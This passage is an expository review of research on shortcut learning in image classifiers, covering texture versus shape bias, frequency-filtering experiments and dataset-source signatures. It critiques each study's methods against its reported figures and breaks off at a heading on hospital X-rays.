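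The texture test was also milder than the shape test. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, 6 by 6 shuffling leaves 18% of the shape information, while a bilateral filter nearly identical to the one used in the test leaves 52% of the texture information. Retained accuracies of 28% and 80% are hard to compare when the tests remove such different amounts of information. Jiang and colleagues responded to this kind of problem by trying to equalise the damage, which reversed the ranking.

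A small drop in accuracy after removing a cue can also be misleading, because photographs usually contain several cues that are each enough to identify the object. The two-weight model with two perfect cues still gave the right answer without its stronger cue, so in a removal test it would have seemed to hardly rely on that cue.

Shuffling also creates seams between tiles. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from images shuffled in 8 by 8 tiles onto the intact photographs. The basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% after real shuffling, so the seams could account for about half of the loss. The network trained with the modern recipe kept 55% with the seams alone and 34% after real shuffling. Its main advantage is therefore unlikely to be familiarity with seams, which it could have gained because the recipe pastes rectangular pieces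 of one training image into another.

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, found a way to rearrange an image's parts without cutting them up. They trained a network with a small receptive field, froze it, and trained a second network on its feature maps, with the features either in their proper positions or in one random order used for every image. With the proper positions, the second network improved accuracy considerably on hand-drawn sketches but only a little on ImageNet and on animal photographs. With the random order, the improvement disappeared for the photographs and shrank for the sketches. Convolutional networks can evidently learn how parts fit together, but doing so adds little to their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

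### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues still compared shape and texture but stopped putting both in one image. They had asked people to name both cues in the original conflict images, and people got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. When convolutional networks could choose any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The shape-bias formula leaves out the other answers, about three quarters of the total, because they matched neither cue.

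Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes, such as hourglasses, have distinctive shapes, and the researchers reduced these objects to white contours on black. The other ten, such as strawberries, have distinctive surfaces, so the researchers cut patches from inside each object and rearranged them to remove any outline. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

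A network's score for each cue is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct class among all 1,000. A network that ranks the correct class first in half of the images and tenth in the others scores (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. The next table compares these scores with the usual shape bias:

| Network | Shape score | Texture score | Usual shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 6.5% |
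| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on photographs and stylised images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 36.6% |
| ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 73.8% |

The BagNet scores suggest that the images work as intended, since a network limited to tiny patches recognises almost none of the contours. The last row is a strong argument against the old measure, because adversarial training more than tripled the shape bias of ResNet-50 but made the network worse at recognising shapes.

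ResNet-50's nearly equal scores are harder to interpret, because the shapes and textures come from different classes. The network recognizes objects such as hourglasses by their contours about as well as it recognizes objects such as strawberries by their surfaces, but this doesn't mean that it uses shape and texture equally in a photograph of a dog, where both are present. The results also depend heavily on the choice of classes. As one check of the benchmark, Kim and colleagues confirmed that training methods meant to promote shape increased the preference for it. With less distinctive classes, none of these increases was statistically significant.

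### The same tiles in two arrangements

A network could recognise the contour of an hourglass from one characteristic piece, so even a high shape score doesn't prove that it relates distant parts of an object. To test for this, Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square tiles, arranged to form a different animal in each, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit for a pair only if it correctly names both animals from a list of nine.

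| Network | Pairs correct, out of 72 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained with class labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| SigLIP, a similar transformer trained on images with captions | 56 | 77.8% |

Random guessing would get about one pair right. The BagNets do little better, so the small patterns that form where tiles meet are not enough to solve the task. The researchers cropped the pictures from 256 to 224 pixels before testing, so the two members of a pair no longer contain exactly the same pixels. Given the BagNets' low scores, this difference evidently gave them little help.

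ResNet-50 gets only 16.7% of pairs right, but it seems to use the arrangement to some extent. A network that ignored the arrangement completely would give the same answer to both pictures and never get a pair right. If ResNet-50's successes on the two pictures were independent, its score would correspond to about 41% of single pictures (0.41² ≈ 0.167), compared with 11% for guessing.

Training on stylised images, which greatly increases shape bias, had little or no effect on this score, but Kim and colleagues found that it helped networks recognise contours. Both results make sense if stylised training helps a network recognise pieces of an outline without teaching it how the pieces fit together.

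The two transformers in the table have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.4% and 75.0%, so good performance there doesn't require much processing of whole shapes. Part of SigLIP's lead may simply come from its training data. The test pictures imitate paintings, and the captioned images used to train SigLIP probably include many more paintings than ImageNet does. Testing both networks on ordinary paintings of the same nine animals would show how much this difference matters.

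### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the dispute is about definitions. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* defines texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, and for manufactured objects it used pictures of many copies side by side, such as a crowd of bottles for the bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as local shape. If a network classifies an image as "bottle" because it detects the necks of small bottles all over the outline of a bear, this counts as a texture response under the first definition and as reliance on local shape under the second.

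The two studies also measured different things, so both sets of results can be correct. A ResNet-50 may follow texture when texture contradicts shape, yet lose little accuracy when a filter weakens the texture in photographs where the two agree.

Neither side's results suggest that older networks recognise objects mainly by their overall outline. BagNet nearly matches them using patches 33 pixels wide, and a basic ResNet-50 loses almost three quarters of its accuracy when tiles of about that size are shuffled. It also fails on most of the anagrams. The evidence that these networks depend heavily on small-scale structure is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this structure is texture.

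Both sides also agree that training can change this. Transformers can also prefer texture early in training. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed a CLIP transformer through training and found that its texture bias was strong at first and gradually declined.

### When texture is a shortcut

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* suggests that networks may be taking a shortcut by focusing on local textures. Some local cues are clearly shortcuts. Fingers predict a tench only because of how people photograph the fish, and a rule based on fingers fails when the tench is in the water. But a zebra's stripes are part of the animal and appear in any setting. In Burgert and colleagues' experiments, zebras, corn and stone walls were among the classes that suffered least from tile shuffling, and it would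 be odd to call the networks' reliance on local cues for these classes a fault. They also found that networks depended more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images than on everyday photographs, probably because texture is much of what distinguishes a field from a residential area.

A cat with elephant skin has no correct label, just as the automaton images with one side shuffled had none, so following the texture in a conflict image is not in itself an error. The researchers told their participants that "there is no right or wrong answer".

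Discarding texture altogether also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images gave the right top answer for 60.2% of them, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on photographs gave 76.7%. Without the fine-tuning, accuracy was 74.6%, but errors on photographs with noise, blur, bad weather and similar damage fell by about a tenth. Such damage changes how an object's surface looks but not what the object is, so a network that fails because of it has relied on texture too much.

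Whether texture is a shortcut therefore depends on the class and on the images the network must handle. A direct test would use real objects with unusual surfaces, such as hairless cats, shorn sheep and bronze horses. If a network recognises furry cats but not hairless ones, its rule for cats is a shortcut, regardless of its shape bias.

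## Frequency patterns that people barely notice

Shuffled tiles and cats with elephant skin look odd to anyone. Researchers can also change an image's statistics in ways people hardly notice, by breaking the image down into waves and deleting some of them.

### Splitting an image into waves

The waves in a Fourier transform are striped patterns in which brightness rises and falls smoothly. A pattern's frequency is the number of times it rises and falls across the image. Low frequencies are wide stripes that carry broad shading and an object's large shapes, while high frequencies are narrow stripes that carry fur, grain and the sharpness of edges. An image 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles from left to right, at which point light and dark alternate from one pixel to the next. Frequency zero has no stripes and is the image's average brightness.

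In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a pattern with ten cycles typically has about a hundredth of the power of a pattern with one. Deleting many of the high frequencies therefore changes the look of a photograph very little. A Fourier filter deletes them by transforming the image, multiplying the result by a mask of ones and zeros, and transforming it back.

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, applied two kinds of frequency mask to CIFAR-10 and to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The radial mask keeps only frequencies within a certain distance of zero. That distance was 11 for CIFAR-10, which leaves 377 of the 1,024 frequencies in a 32-by-32 image, and 4.25 for SVHN, which leaves 61. The random mask gives each frequency a 10% chance of being deleted. Jo and Bengio drew this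 mask once and applied it to every image, so it leaves the same faint trace in all of them.

Filtering is the opposite control to pixel shuffling, which keeps the histogram but destroys the object. A filtered object stays recognisable, but its neighbouring pixels relate differently. The radial mask, for example, makes them more alike. Filtering should barely affect a network that recognises objects by their overall form, but it should reduce the accuracy of one that relies on fine local statistics.

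### Training with one mask and testing with another

Jo and Bengio trained networks on one version of the images and tested them on all three. The table gives the errors of a ResNet with 200 layers on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Radial mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Radial mask | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random mask | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
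| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The largest gap between two test sets was 28 percentage points. A shallower network with 92 layers produced similar gaps, so extra depth hardly helped. On the house-number images, the ordinary network's error rose from 1.9% to 8.3% under the radial mask.

The second row of the table shows how much of the ordinary network's drop in accuracy comes from the damage to the images. A network trained on radially filtered photographs has an error rate of only 7.1% on such photographs, so lost information accounts for about 2 points of the ordinary network's 18-point drop. The other 16 come from the rule it learned. For the house numbers, where the mask removes much more, a network trained on filtered images still has an error rate of 4.9%, so lost information explains nearly half of the drop.

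Unfamiliarity is also a weaker explanation than it seems. The network trained with the radial mask had never seen fine detail, yet it did slightly better on unfiltered photographs than on filtered ones. Removing high frequencies, however, did a lot of harm to the network that had trained with them.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) used an even harsher filter, which kept only the 81 lowest frequencies of each CIFAR-10 image, those within a radius of 5. A standard network scored 18.6% on these images, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. A network trained with a penalty that steered it towards low frequencies scored 78.3%.

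Jo and Bengio conclude that current networks learn surface regularities and not high-level abstractions. I don't think their results support the claim that networks fail to learn abstractions. The ordinary network still classified 77% of the radially filtered photographs correctly, which means much of what it had learned still worked on them. They also rely on example images to show that the objects remain recognisable, and did not test this with people.

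Training on all three versions closed most of the gap. Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the network anything deeper, and suspect that some other alteration would open a new gap. That may well be true, but it makes their hypothesis hard to refute, because no network could perform well under every filter that someone might invent.

### How much the high frequencies contain

The ordinary network's dependence on fine detail fits a common belief that shortcuts lie in high frequencies. Much of this belief goes back to *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019). They split CIFAR-10 photographs into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12. They showed eight photographs that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high-frequency part, which people can barely see, but incorrectly from the low-frequency part,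 which looks almost identical to the original.

The researchers selected those eight, and another experiment in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. They trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of each photograph, then tested them on unaltered photographs. With the split at a radius of 8, training on low frequencies gave 71.5% accuracy and training on high frequencies gave 9.2%, no better than guessing. Rules learned from low frequencies evidently transfer much better to whole photographs.

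High frequencies still contain information about the class. The networks trained on them were tested on images that also contained low frequencies, which are far stronger and which the networks had never seen. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, avoided this mismatch by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, their networks reached about 50% accuracy from high frequencies that people can hardly see. Accuracy also exceeded 30% from low frequencies alone, when the images had become simple blobs of colour. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so both high and low frequencies predict the label.

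### Which frequencies a class depends on

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) used synthetic images to test whether a network learns low or high frequencies first when both are useful. They divided the frequencies into four bands and made one dataset for each band. In each dataset, one class contains only the chosen band, two classes contain everything except that band, and the fourth contains all the bands. One of the two classes without the band also has a set of diagonal frequencies that no other class shares.

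A ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first in all four datasets, even when that class's band was the highest. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network first learns whichever frequencies best distinguish the classes, whether high or low. The high-band dataset is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the class with only high frequencies is also the only class without low ones. The network could have recognised it by the absence of broad light and dark areas. A fairer test would give every class the same low frequencies and vary only the high ones.

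For photographs, the researchers used ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each class, they counted how many other classes had a lower average amplitude at each frequency and subtracted the number that had a higher one. Zebras stood out for their strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbirds had less energy than the other classes at almost every frequency. The network learned these two classes unusually early.

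Measuring only the energy at each frequency ignores phase, which determines where the stripes of each wave lie and usually matters more for recognition. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined the amplitudes of one object with the phases of another. People chose the object that supplied the phases 97.4% of the time, and four models that answer questions about images did so more than 99% of the time. These models are not plain convolutional networks, but the result makes it unlikely that the energy at each frequency is the whole cue.

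Wang and colleagues tested which frequencies the trained network used by deleting one frequency at a time from all the images of a class and recording how much the loss rose. For each class, they made a mask that kept only the 5% of frequencies whose deletion raised the loss most. They then filtered every test image with this mask and counted how many images of the class the network still recognised and how many images of other classes it now mistook for that class. They treat high values of both as signs of a shortcut.

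| Network and class | Recognised, full image | Recognised, top 5% only | Others mistaken for it, top 5% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18, airliner | 96% | 8% | 0.4% |
| VGG-16, container ship | 96% | 70% | 42% |
| ResNet-18 with stylised training images, Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |

Averaged over the ten classes, the ordinary ResNet-18 recognised 29% of images from their top 5% of frequencies, compared with 92% of full images. Most classes therefore need more than a few frequencies. In the last row, training on stylised images discouraged reliance on texture, as intended, but the network then came to depend on a few frequencies that outline a cat.

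The figures in the last column have two possible explanations. The mask may preserve a cue that the network normally uses, or the filtered images may be so strange that the network, which must put every image into one of ten classes, assigns them to a default class. Testing masks with the same number of frequencies, chosen at random from the same parts of the spectrum, would help distinguish between these explanations.

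Wang and colleagues then tested the networks on paintings, toys, sketches and other renditions of related classes. Pictures of horses stand in for zebras, so an answer counts as correct only if the network labels a horse a zebra. The ordinary ResNet-18 did this for 3% of the pictures. The researchers take the low score as evidence that the network relies on stripes and has not learned the animal's shape. The network may still have learned the shape, because even one that recognized zebras perfectly would not label a horse a zebra.

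The fishing boats that stand in for container ships are a better test. Five of the six networks recognised them more often than they recognised the average class, which fits the idea that a similar texture helps. The paper makes the same claim for tabby cats standing in for Siamese cats, but its figures support this only for the network trained on stylised images, and by less than half a point.

### Searching all of ImageNet

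Testing frequencies one at a time is slow, and it misses frequencies that matter only in combination. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* estimates that this older method would need 354 days on ImageNet with one graphics processor. The newer search takes about nine days.

The researchers start the search by dividing the spectrum into large patches and keeping a random 60% of them. They filter training images to keep only those frequencies, measure the loss for each class, and repeat this with hundreds of random selections. They keep the best selections for each class, divide the patches into smaller ones, and again keep 60%. After six rounds, 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of the frequencies remain.

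A class counts as having a shortcut if the network recognises more than a threshold share of its test images from these frequencies alone. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes had a shortcut at different thresholds. CCT is a compact transformer that begins with convolutions, and ViT-B is an ordinary vision transformer.

| Share of images recognised | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | CCT | ViT-B |
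|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 343 | 421 | 781 | 520 |
| More than 50% | 22 | 33 | 142 | 54 |
| More than 70% | 7 | 5 | 34 | 7 |
| More than 90% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Strong cases are rare, though a more thorough search might find more. On ImageNet-10, where both methods could run, a ResNet-18 recognised 88% of airliners from the frequencies the newer method found, compared with 8% from those the older method found. On CIFAR-10, repeated searches sometimes selected different frequencies that produced similar-looking stripes, so a "frequency shortcut" is better understood as a type of pattern than as a particular set of frequencies.

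In the strongest case, the window screen, ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the full photographs but 94% of the filtered ones. The researchers infer that the network relies mainly on a simple texture. However, an image made from a few scattered frequencies tends to look like a mesh whatever it originally showed. The definition in the 2023 study would have revealed this problem because it counted how many other images the network classified as window screens after masking, but the newer definition omits that count.

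The effect of these patterns on other test sets depends on whether the images keep the texture. Networks did better on the shortcut classes than on the rest in both ImageNet-v2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, and ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and bad weather. They did worse on the shortcut classes in ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and toys, and about equally well on both groups in pencil sketches.

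The first two test sets can therefore overstate a network's ability, because they still contain the pattern it relies on. But the classes that a network can recognise from 5% of the frequencies may just be easy, which would explain the good results without any shortcut. The reversal on ImageNet-R is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because easy classes should have kept their lead. Even so, reliance on these patterns did not make a network fragile in general. CCT and ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but CCT scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C and ResNet-50 scored 48.9%, even though CCT had by far the most shortcut classes.

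### When the lowest frequency does the damage

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly show objects with characteristic outlines. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images whose classes depend on fine patterns, including stained tissue, fabrics and types of ground. They found low-frequency shortcuts in this setting, rather than the high-frequency ones we might expect.

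They used the cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, and grouped frequencies into diagonals from coarse to fine. They trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary images, then removed one diagonal at a time from the test images. They call the resulting drop in accuracy that diagonal's contribution. The lowest-frequency diagonal contributed 28% for the ground images and 24% for the tissue images. On CIFAR-10, the contributions were spread much more evenly across the diagonals.

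New networks trained and tested on images without the lowest diagonals were up to 10 points more accurate, even though losing useful information should make a network worse. On tissue images, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%, close to the 90% of Hibou-L, a model more than ten times larger and pretrained on tissue images. On CIFAR-10, it rose by only 0.6 points.

The detailed results for the ground images suggest a simpler description of the problem. The table averages six training set-ups for each of two optimisers:

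| Lowest diagonals removed | Accuracy with SGD | Accuracy with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| 8 | 75.9% | 75.3% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first diagonal. In a cosine transform of the whole image, this diagonal contains one number per colour channel, proportional to the channel's average, so removing it subtracts the image's average colour. For these images, then, the low-frequency shortcut is mostly a marginal statistic, which shuffling the pixels would not change.

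The earlier two-weight model, in which a cue's amplitude counts twice, suggests why a network would rely on average colour. The lowest frequencies have by far the largest amplitudes in most photographs, so they can dominate early training even if finer patterns predict the class better.

"Shortcut" may not be the right word for this use of average colour. A shortcut usually works on test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images, but this cue lowers accuracy even on those. The network may be using average colour partly to memorise particular training scenes, which would make the problem closer to overfitting. Şirin and colleagues deliberately widen the definition to include such cases. The results for galaxy and satellite images fit the usual definition better, because removing low frequencies lowered accuracy by about 1 point on ordinary test images but raised it by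 3 to 7 points on corrupted ones.

The largest gains came with artificial fog, which reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks by as much as 70 points. Removing low frequencies recovered up to 40 points. Some of this recovery must come from the filter itself, because fog mostly adds low frequencies and the researchers filtered the test images after adding it, which removed much of the fog. Their results on photographs of objects in new surroundings, such as rabbits on rock instead of grass, do not have this problem. Those gains were 4 and 8 points in the two cases they highlight.

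The filter improved accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of network and texture dataset, and both exceptions were vision transformers trained on fabrics. CLIP did much worse without low frequencies when the researchers kept its pretrained layers fixed and trained only a new final layer. They present the filter as a diagnostic tool rather than the best remedy.

They also say that their CIFAR-10 results agree with Jo and Bengio's, but they give the radius of the CIFAR-10 mask as 4.25, which was the radius for house numbers. The CIFAR-10 mask kept about six times as many frequencies, so the comparison doesn't work as stated.

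### Frequencies on both sides of human vision

If shortcuts can use high or low frequencies, it may be more useful to compare them with the frequencies people use. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to photographs in one frequency band at a time and measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50% on a 16-way classification task. For the 14 people tested, only noise in a narrow band, roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image, reduced accuracy much. For the 76 networks tested, the band was two to four times as wide and extended to both lower and higher frequencies.

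A network can therefore depend on frequencies above the human band, such as fine grain, or below it, such as average colour. People would hardly notice a change in either. The exact limits apply to photographs 224 pixels wide, not to CIFAR-10 images, which are too small to contain 28 cycles across.

Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training and added noise both push networks towards low frequencies, which makes them more resistant to noise and blur but weaker against some other corruptions. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with very low contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Even training with noise that had the same frequencies as fog reduced accuracy in the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog has structure that its average spectrum does not capture, which is a reason to be cautious about explanations based on frequency alone.

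Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, trained convolutional networks to favour particular spatial frequency bands. Favouring low frequencies made the networks only modestly more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors. Favouring the band that humans rely on did not help and sometimes made the networks less resistant.

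Removing high frequencies from images seems to make a network's mistakes more like ours. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), a large CLIP model's agreement with people about which images are hard rose to 0.38 after this filtering, compared with an average of 0.43 between people. The researchers' explanation is that the eye and the first stages of the visual system already filter out much of this detail, so the unfiltered network received information that the people did not.

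## Recognising where an image came from: web datasets and hospitals

Much of the fine detail that people overlook in an image comes from how it was made rather than what it shows. Cameras and scanners differ in contrast, sharpness and noise, websites compress files differently, and the people who assemble datasets prefer different subjects. Together, these differences can identify an image's source. If a label is more common in some sources than in others, a network that recognises the source can use it to predict the label.

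### From a source to a label

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 40% of the first hospital's images but only 5% of the second's. A network that can recognise only the hospital does well by giving every image from the first hospital a higher score. Medical studies usually evaluate such scores by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

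Let *a* be the share of all the images with the disease that come from the first hospital, and *b* its share of all the images without the disease. A rule that goes by hospital alone then has

AUC = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*)

Here *a* is 400/450, or 0.89, and *b* is 600/1,550, or 0.39, so the AUC is 0.75. If both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, *a* would equal *b* and knowing the hospital would be useless. If one hospital supplied only ill patients and the other only healthy ones, the AUC would be 1. Testing on new images from the same two hospitals would not reveal the rule, because the pneumonia rates would differ in the same way.

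### Telling web datasets apart

A convolutional network can often tell which large web dataset an image came from, even though these datasets draw on many places. Liu and He showed this in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) by repeating a test that Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros had introduced in 2011, in which a program has to name the dataset an image came from. They used YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). After training on a million images from each, ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

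The signature is also easy for networks to learn. AlexNet reached 77.8% accuracy, and a ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who had unlimited time to browse the training images, averaged 45.4%.

To test whether the networks were memorising images, Liu and He made three pseudo-datasets, all sampled at random from YFCC. Without random distortions, a network could fit the training images when each set had up to 10,000, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%. With 100,000 images in each set, it could not fit the training data. With the real datasets, more images and stronger distortions both improved accuracy on new images. The networks must therefore have found patterns that the images in a dataset share.

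Liu and He also tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from a pool of six. Accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them. It was between 62.8% and 72.1% in the other four, which are the only ones that contain both DataComp and LAION, two collections drawn from Common Crawl. A network that always recognised the third dataset but guessed between these two would score 66.7%. Images from the same archive evidently have much more similar signatures, even when different teams selected them.

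In this game the signature is the intended signal, so using it is not a shortcut. It would be a shortcut if someone trained a cow detector on cow images from Flickr and images without cows from a shopping site, because the network could then separate the classes without learning anything about cows.

### Colour, local structure and content

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) investigated what the signature consists of. They altered all the images from YFCC, CC and DataComp in the same way, so that only one kind of information remained, and trained a new network on the altered images. They trained for less time than Liu and He, so their accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 82.0%.

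| What remains of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| High frequencies, in grey | 79.2% |
| A copy rebuilt from a compressed code | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Low frequencies, in grey | 70.4% |
| Type of object at each pixel | 69.8% |
| A long written description | 66.1% |
| A one-sentence description | 63.8% |
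| Boxes with the names of the objects | 61.9% |
| All pixels, in one shuffled order for every image | 58.5% |
| All pixels, in a new order for each image | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

Shuffling the pixels in a different order for each image leaves only the histogram, so colour and brightness alone raise accuracy 19 points above chance. The average colour accounts for 15 of those points, mostly because YFCC's photographs are darker than the other images. Shuffling every image in the same order keeps positions consistent across images and adds another 6 points. Position may help because many product pictures have white corners, though the experiment does not show this directly.

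Shuffling tiles of 16 by 16 pixels had almost no effect, and it made little difference whether the order was fixed or random. Local structure is therefore enough to identify the source, and the overall arrangement of a picture adds very little. This weakens Zeng and colleagues' inference, from the results for outlines and distances, that the datasets differ in object shapes and scene geometry. An outline drawing also has local properties, such as line density, that a network could use instead. Shuffling tiles of the outline drawings would show how much of the 73.2% depends on whole shapes.

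The written descriptions give the clearest evidence about content. They cannot contain traces of file compression or sensor noise, but a language model given only one sentence per image still identified the right dataset 63.8% of the time. So a large part of the signature is a real difference in what the images show. YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many digital graphics. The contributions of colour, local structure and content overlap too much to be added together, because a feature such as a white background affects all three.

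Liu and He used another test to separate content from technical traces. They froze a network trained only to identify which dataset an image came from, then trained a new final layer to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was between 27.7% and 34.8%, depending on how many datasets the network had learned to distinguish, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights. The dataset classifier had clearly learned something about objects, although methods designed to learn general features reach about 70% or more.

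They also blurred the images, added noise or reduced their size, and trained new networks on the results. Accuracy stayed above 75% except at 32 by 32 pixels, where it was 68.4%. They conclude that technical traces such as compression are not the main cause of the high accuracy. The experiment shows that a network can do well without most of these traces, but a network trained on the original images may still use them. Testing that network on the altered images would help show whether it does.

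### Blank corners and scrambled images

Smaller collections can contain a signature for each class, for example if someone photographed each object in a separate session. In *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) looked for such signatures in six datasets by training VGG16 on only the top left 20 by 20 pixels of each image, which usually contain no part of the object. Erukude also trained other VGG16 networks on images scrambled by putting either single pixels or larger tiles in random order.

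| Dataset | Guessing | Full image | Corner only | Shuffled pixels | Shuffled 32-pixel tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 10% | 59% | 17% | 10% | 30.3% |
| Natural images | 14.3% | 85% | 27.6% | 40.5% | 38.8% |
| CT scans of lungs | 25% | 70% | 44% | 38% | 42% |
| COIL-20 (objects on a turntable) | 5% | 100% | 27.8% | 20% | 10% |
| Yale faces | 6.7% | 70% | 17.7% | 18.8% | 13.3% |
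| Caltech 20 | 5% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 11.6% | 8.1% |

Classification from the corners was more accurate than guessing in every dataset. For COIL-20, whose objects all stood in front of the same background, this is good evidence of an unintended cue. In ordinary photographs, the corner may contain useful context, such as the sky around an aeroplane. The guessing rates in the table also assume classes of equal size. Where the sizes differ, always naming the largest class is more accurate than the listed rate.

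The scrambled images are harder to interpret. Erukude takes accuracy above chance as a sign of bias, but shuffling the pixels preserves the histogram, and the object contributes to the histogram too. A large white cup has more bright pixels than a small dark toy against any given background. In the Yale dataset, duplicates may also have raised accuracy. Erukude enlarged the set from 165 to 495 images by flipping each one, and a flipped face has exactly the same histogram as the original. If some originals and their flipped copies were divided between the training and test sets, the network could have recognised those test images by their histograms alone.

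Accuracy on COIL-20 fell from 20% to 10% when the tiles grew from one pixel to 32. Larger tiles keep the whole histogram and add local structure, so the images cannot have become less informative. The drop must come from how the network trained on its 1,160 images, so accuracy is a poor measure of how much information the images retain.

Erukude then tried to separate background noise from useful content by transforming the images before training. The Fourier version of an image shows how strong each frequency is but not where it occurs. A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse copy and separate maps of its horizontal, vertical and diagonal details, so it keeps their locations. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy for full images, then for corners.

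| Dataset | Untransformed | Fourier | Haar wavelet | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 59% / 17% | 38% / 10% | 50% / 13% | 55% / 13.9% |
| Natural images | 85% / 27.6% | 76.8% / 22% | 72.8% / 24.5% | 81.7% / 23.5% |
| CT scans | 70% / 44% | 54% / 40% | 69% / 56% | 69% / 42% |
| COIL-20 | 100% / 27.8% | 80% / 26% | 100% / 31.4% | 100% / 25% |
| Yale faces | 70% / 17.7% | 60% / 13% | 80% / 16% | 70% / 17% |
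| Caltech 20 | 36.6% / 12.7% | 30% / 12% | 35% / 12.5% | 39% / 12.2% |

The Fourier transform lowered accuracy everywhere, so it could not separate bias from content. Wavelet transforms and median filters lowered accuracy on full images in the two natural datasets, but mostly left it unchanged or raised it in the rest. Erukude concludes that these two methods can separate background noise from useful context.

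There is little evidence for this. Using wavelets raised accuracy on the COIL-20 corners by 3.6 points, or five of 140 test images, and slightly lowered it on the Yale corners. Accuracy improved by much only on the CT corners, from 44% to 56%, and combining the wavelets with a median filter lowered it to 33.4%. Even a consistent pattern would only distinguish one type of dataset from another. To show that a transform separates bias from content, someone would have to add a known background signal to half the copies of a dataset and check that the transform detects it.

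### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

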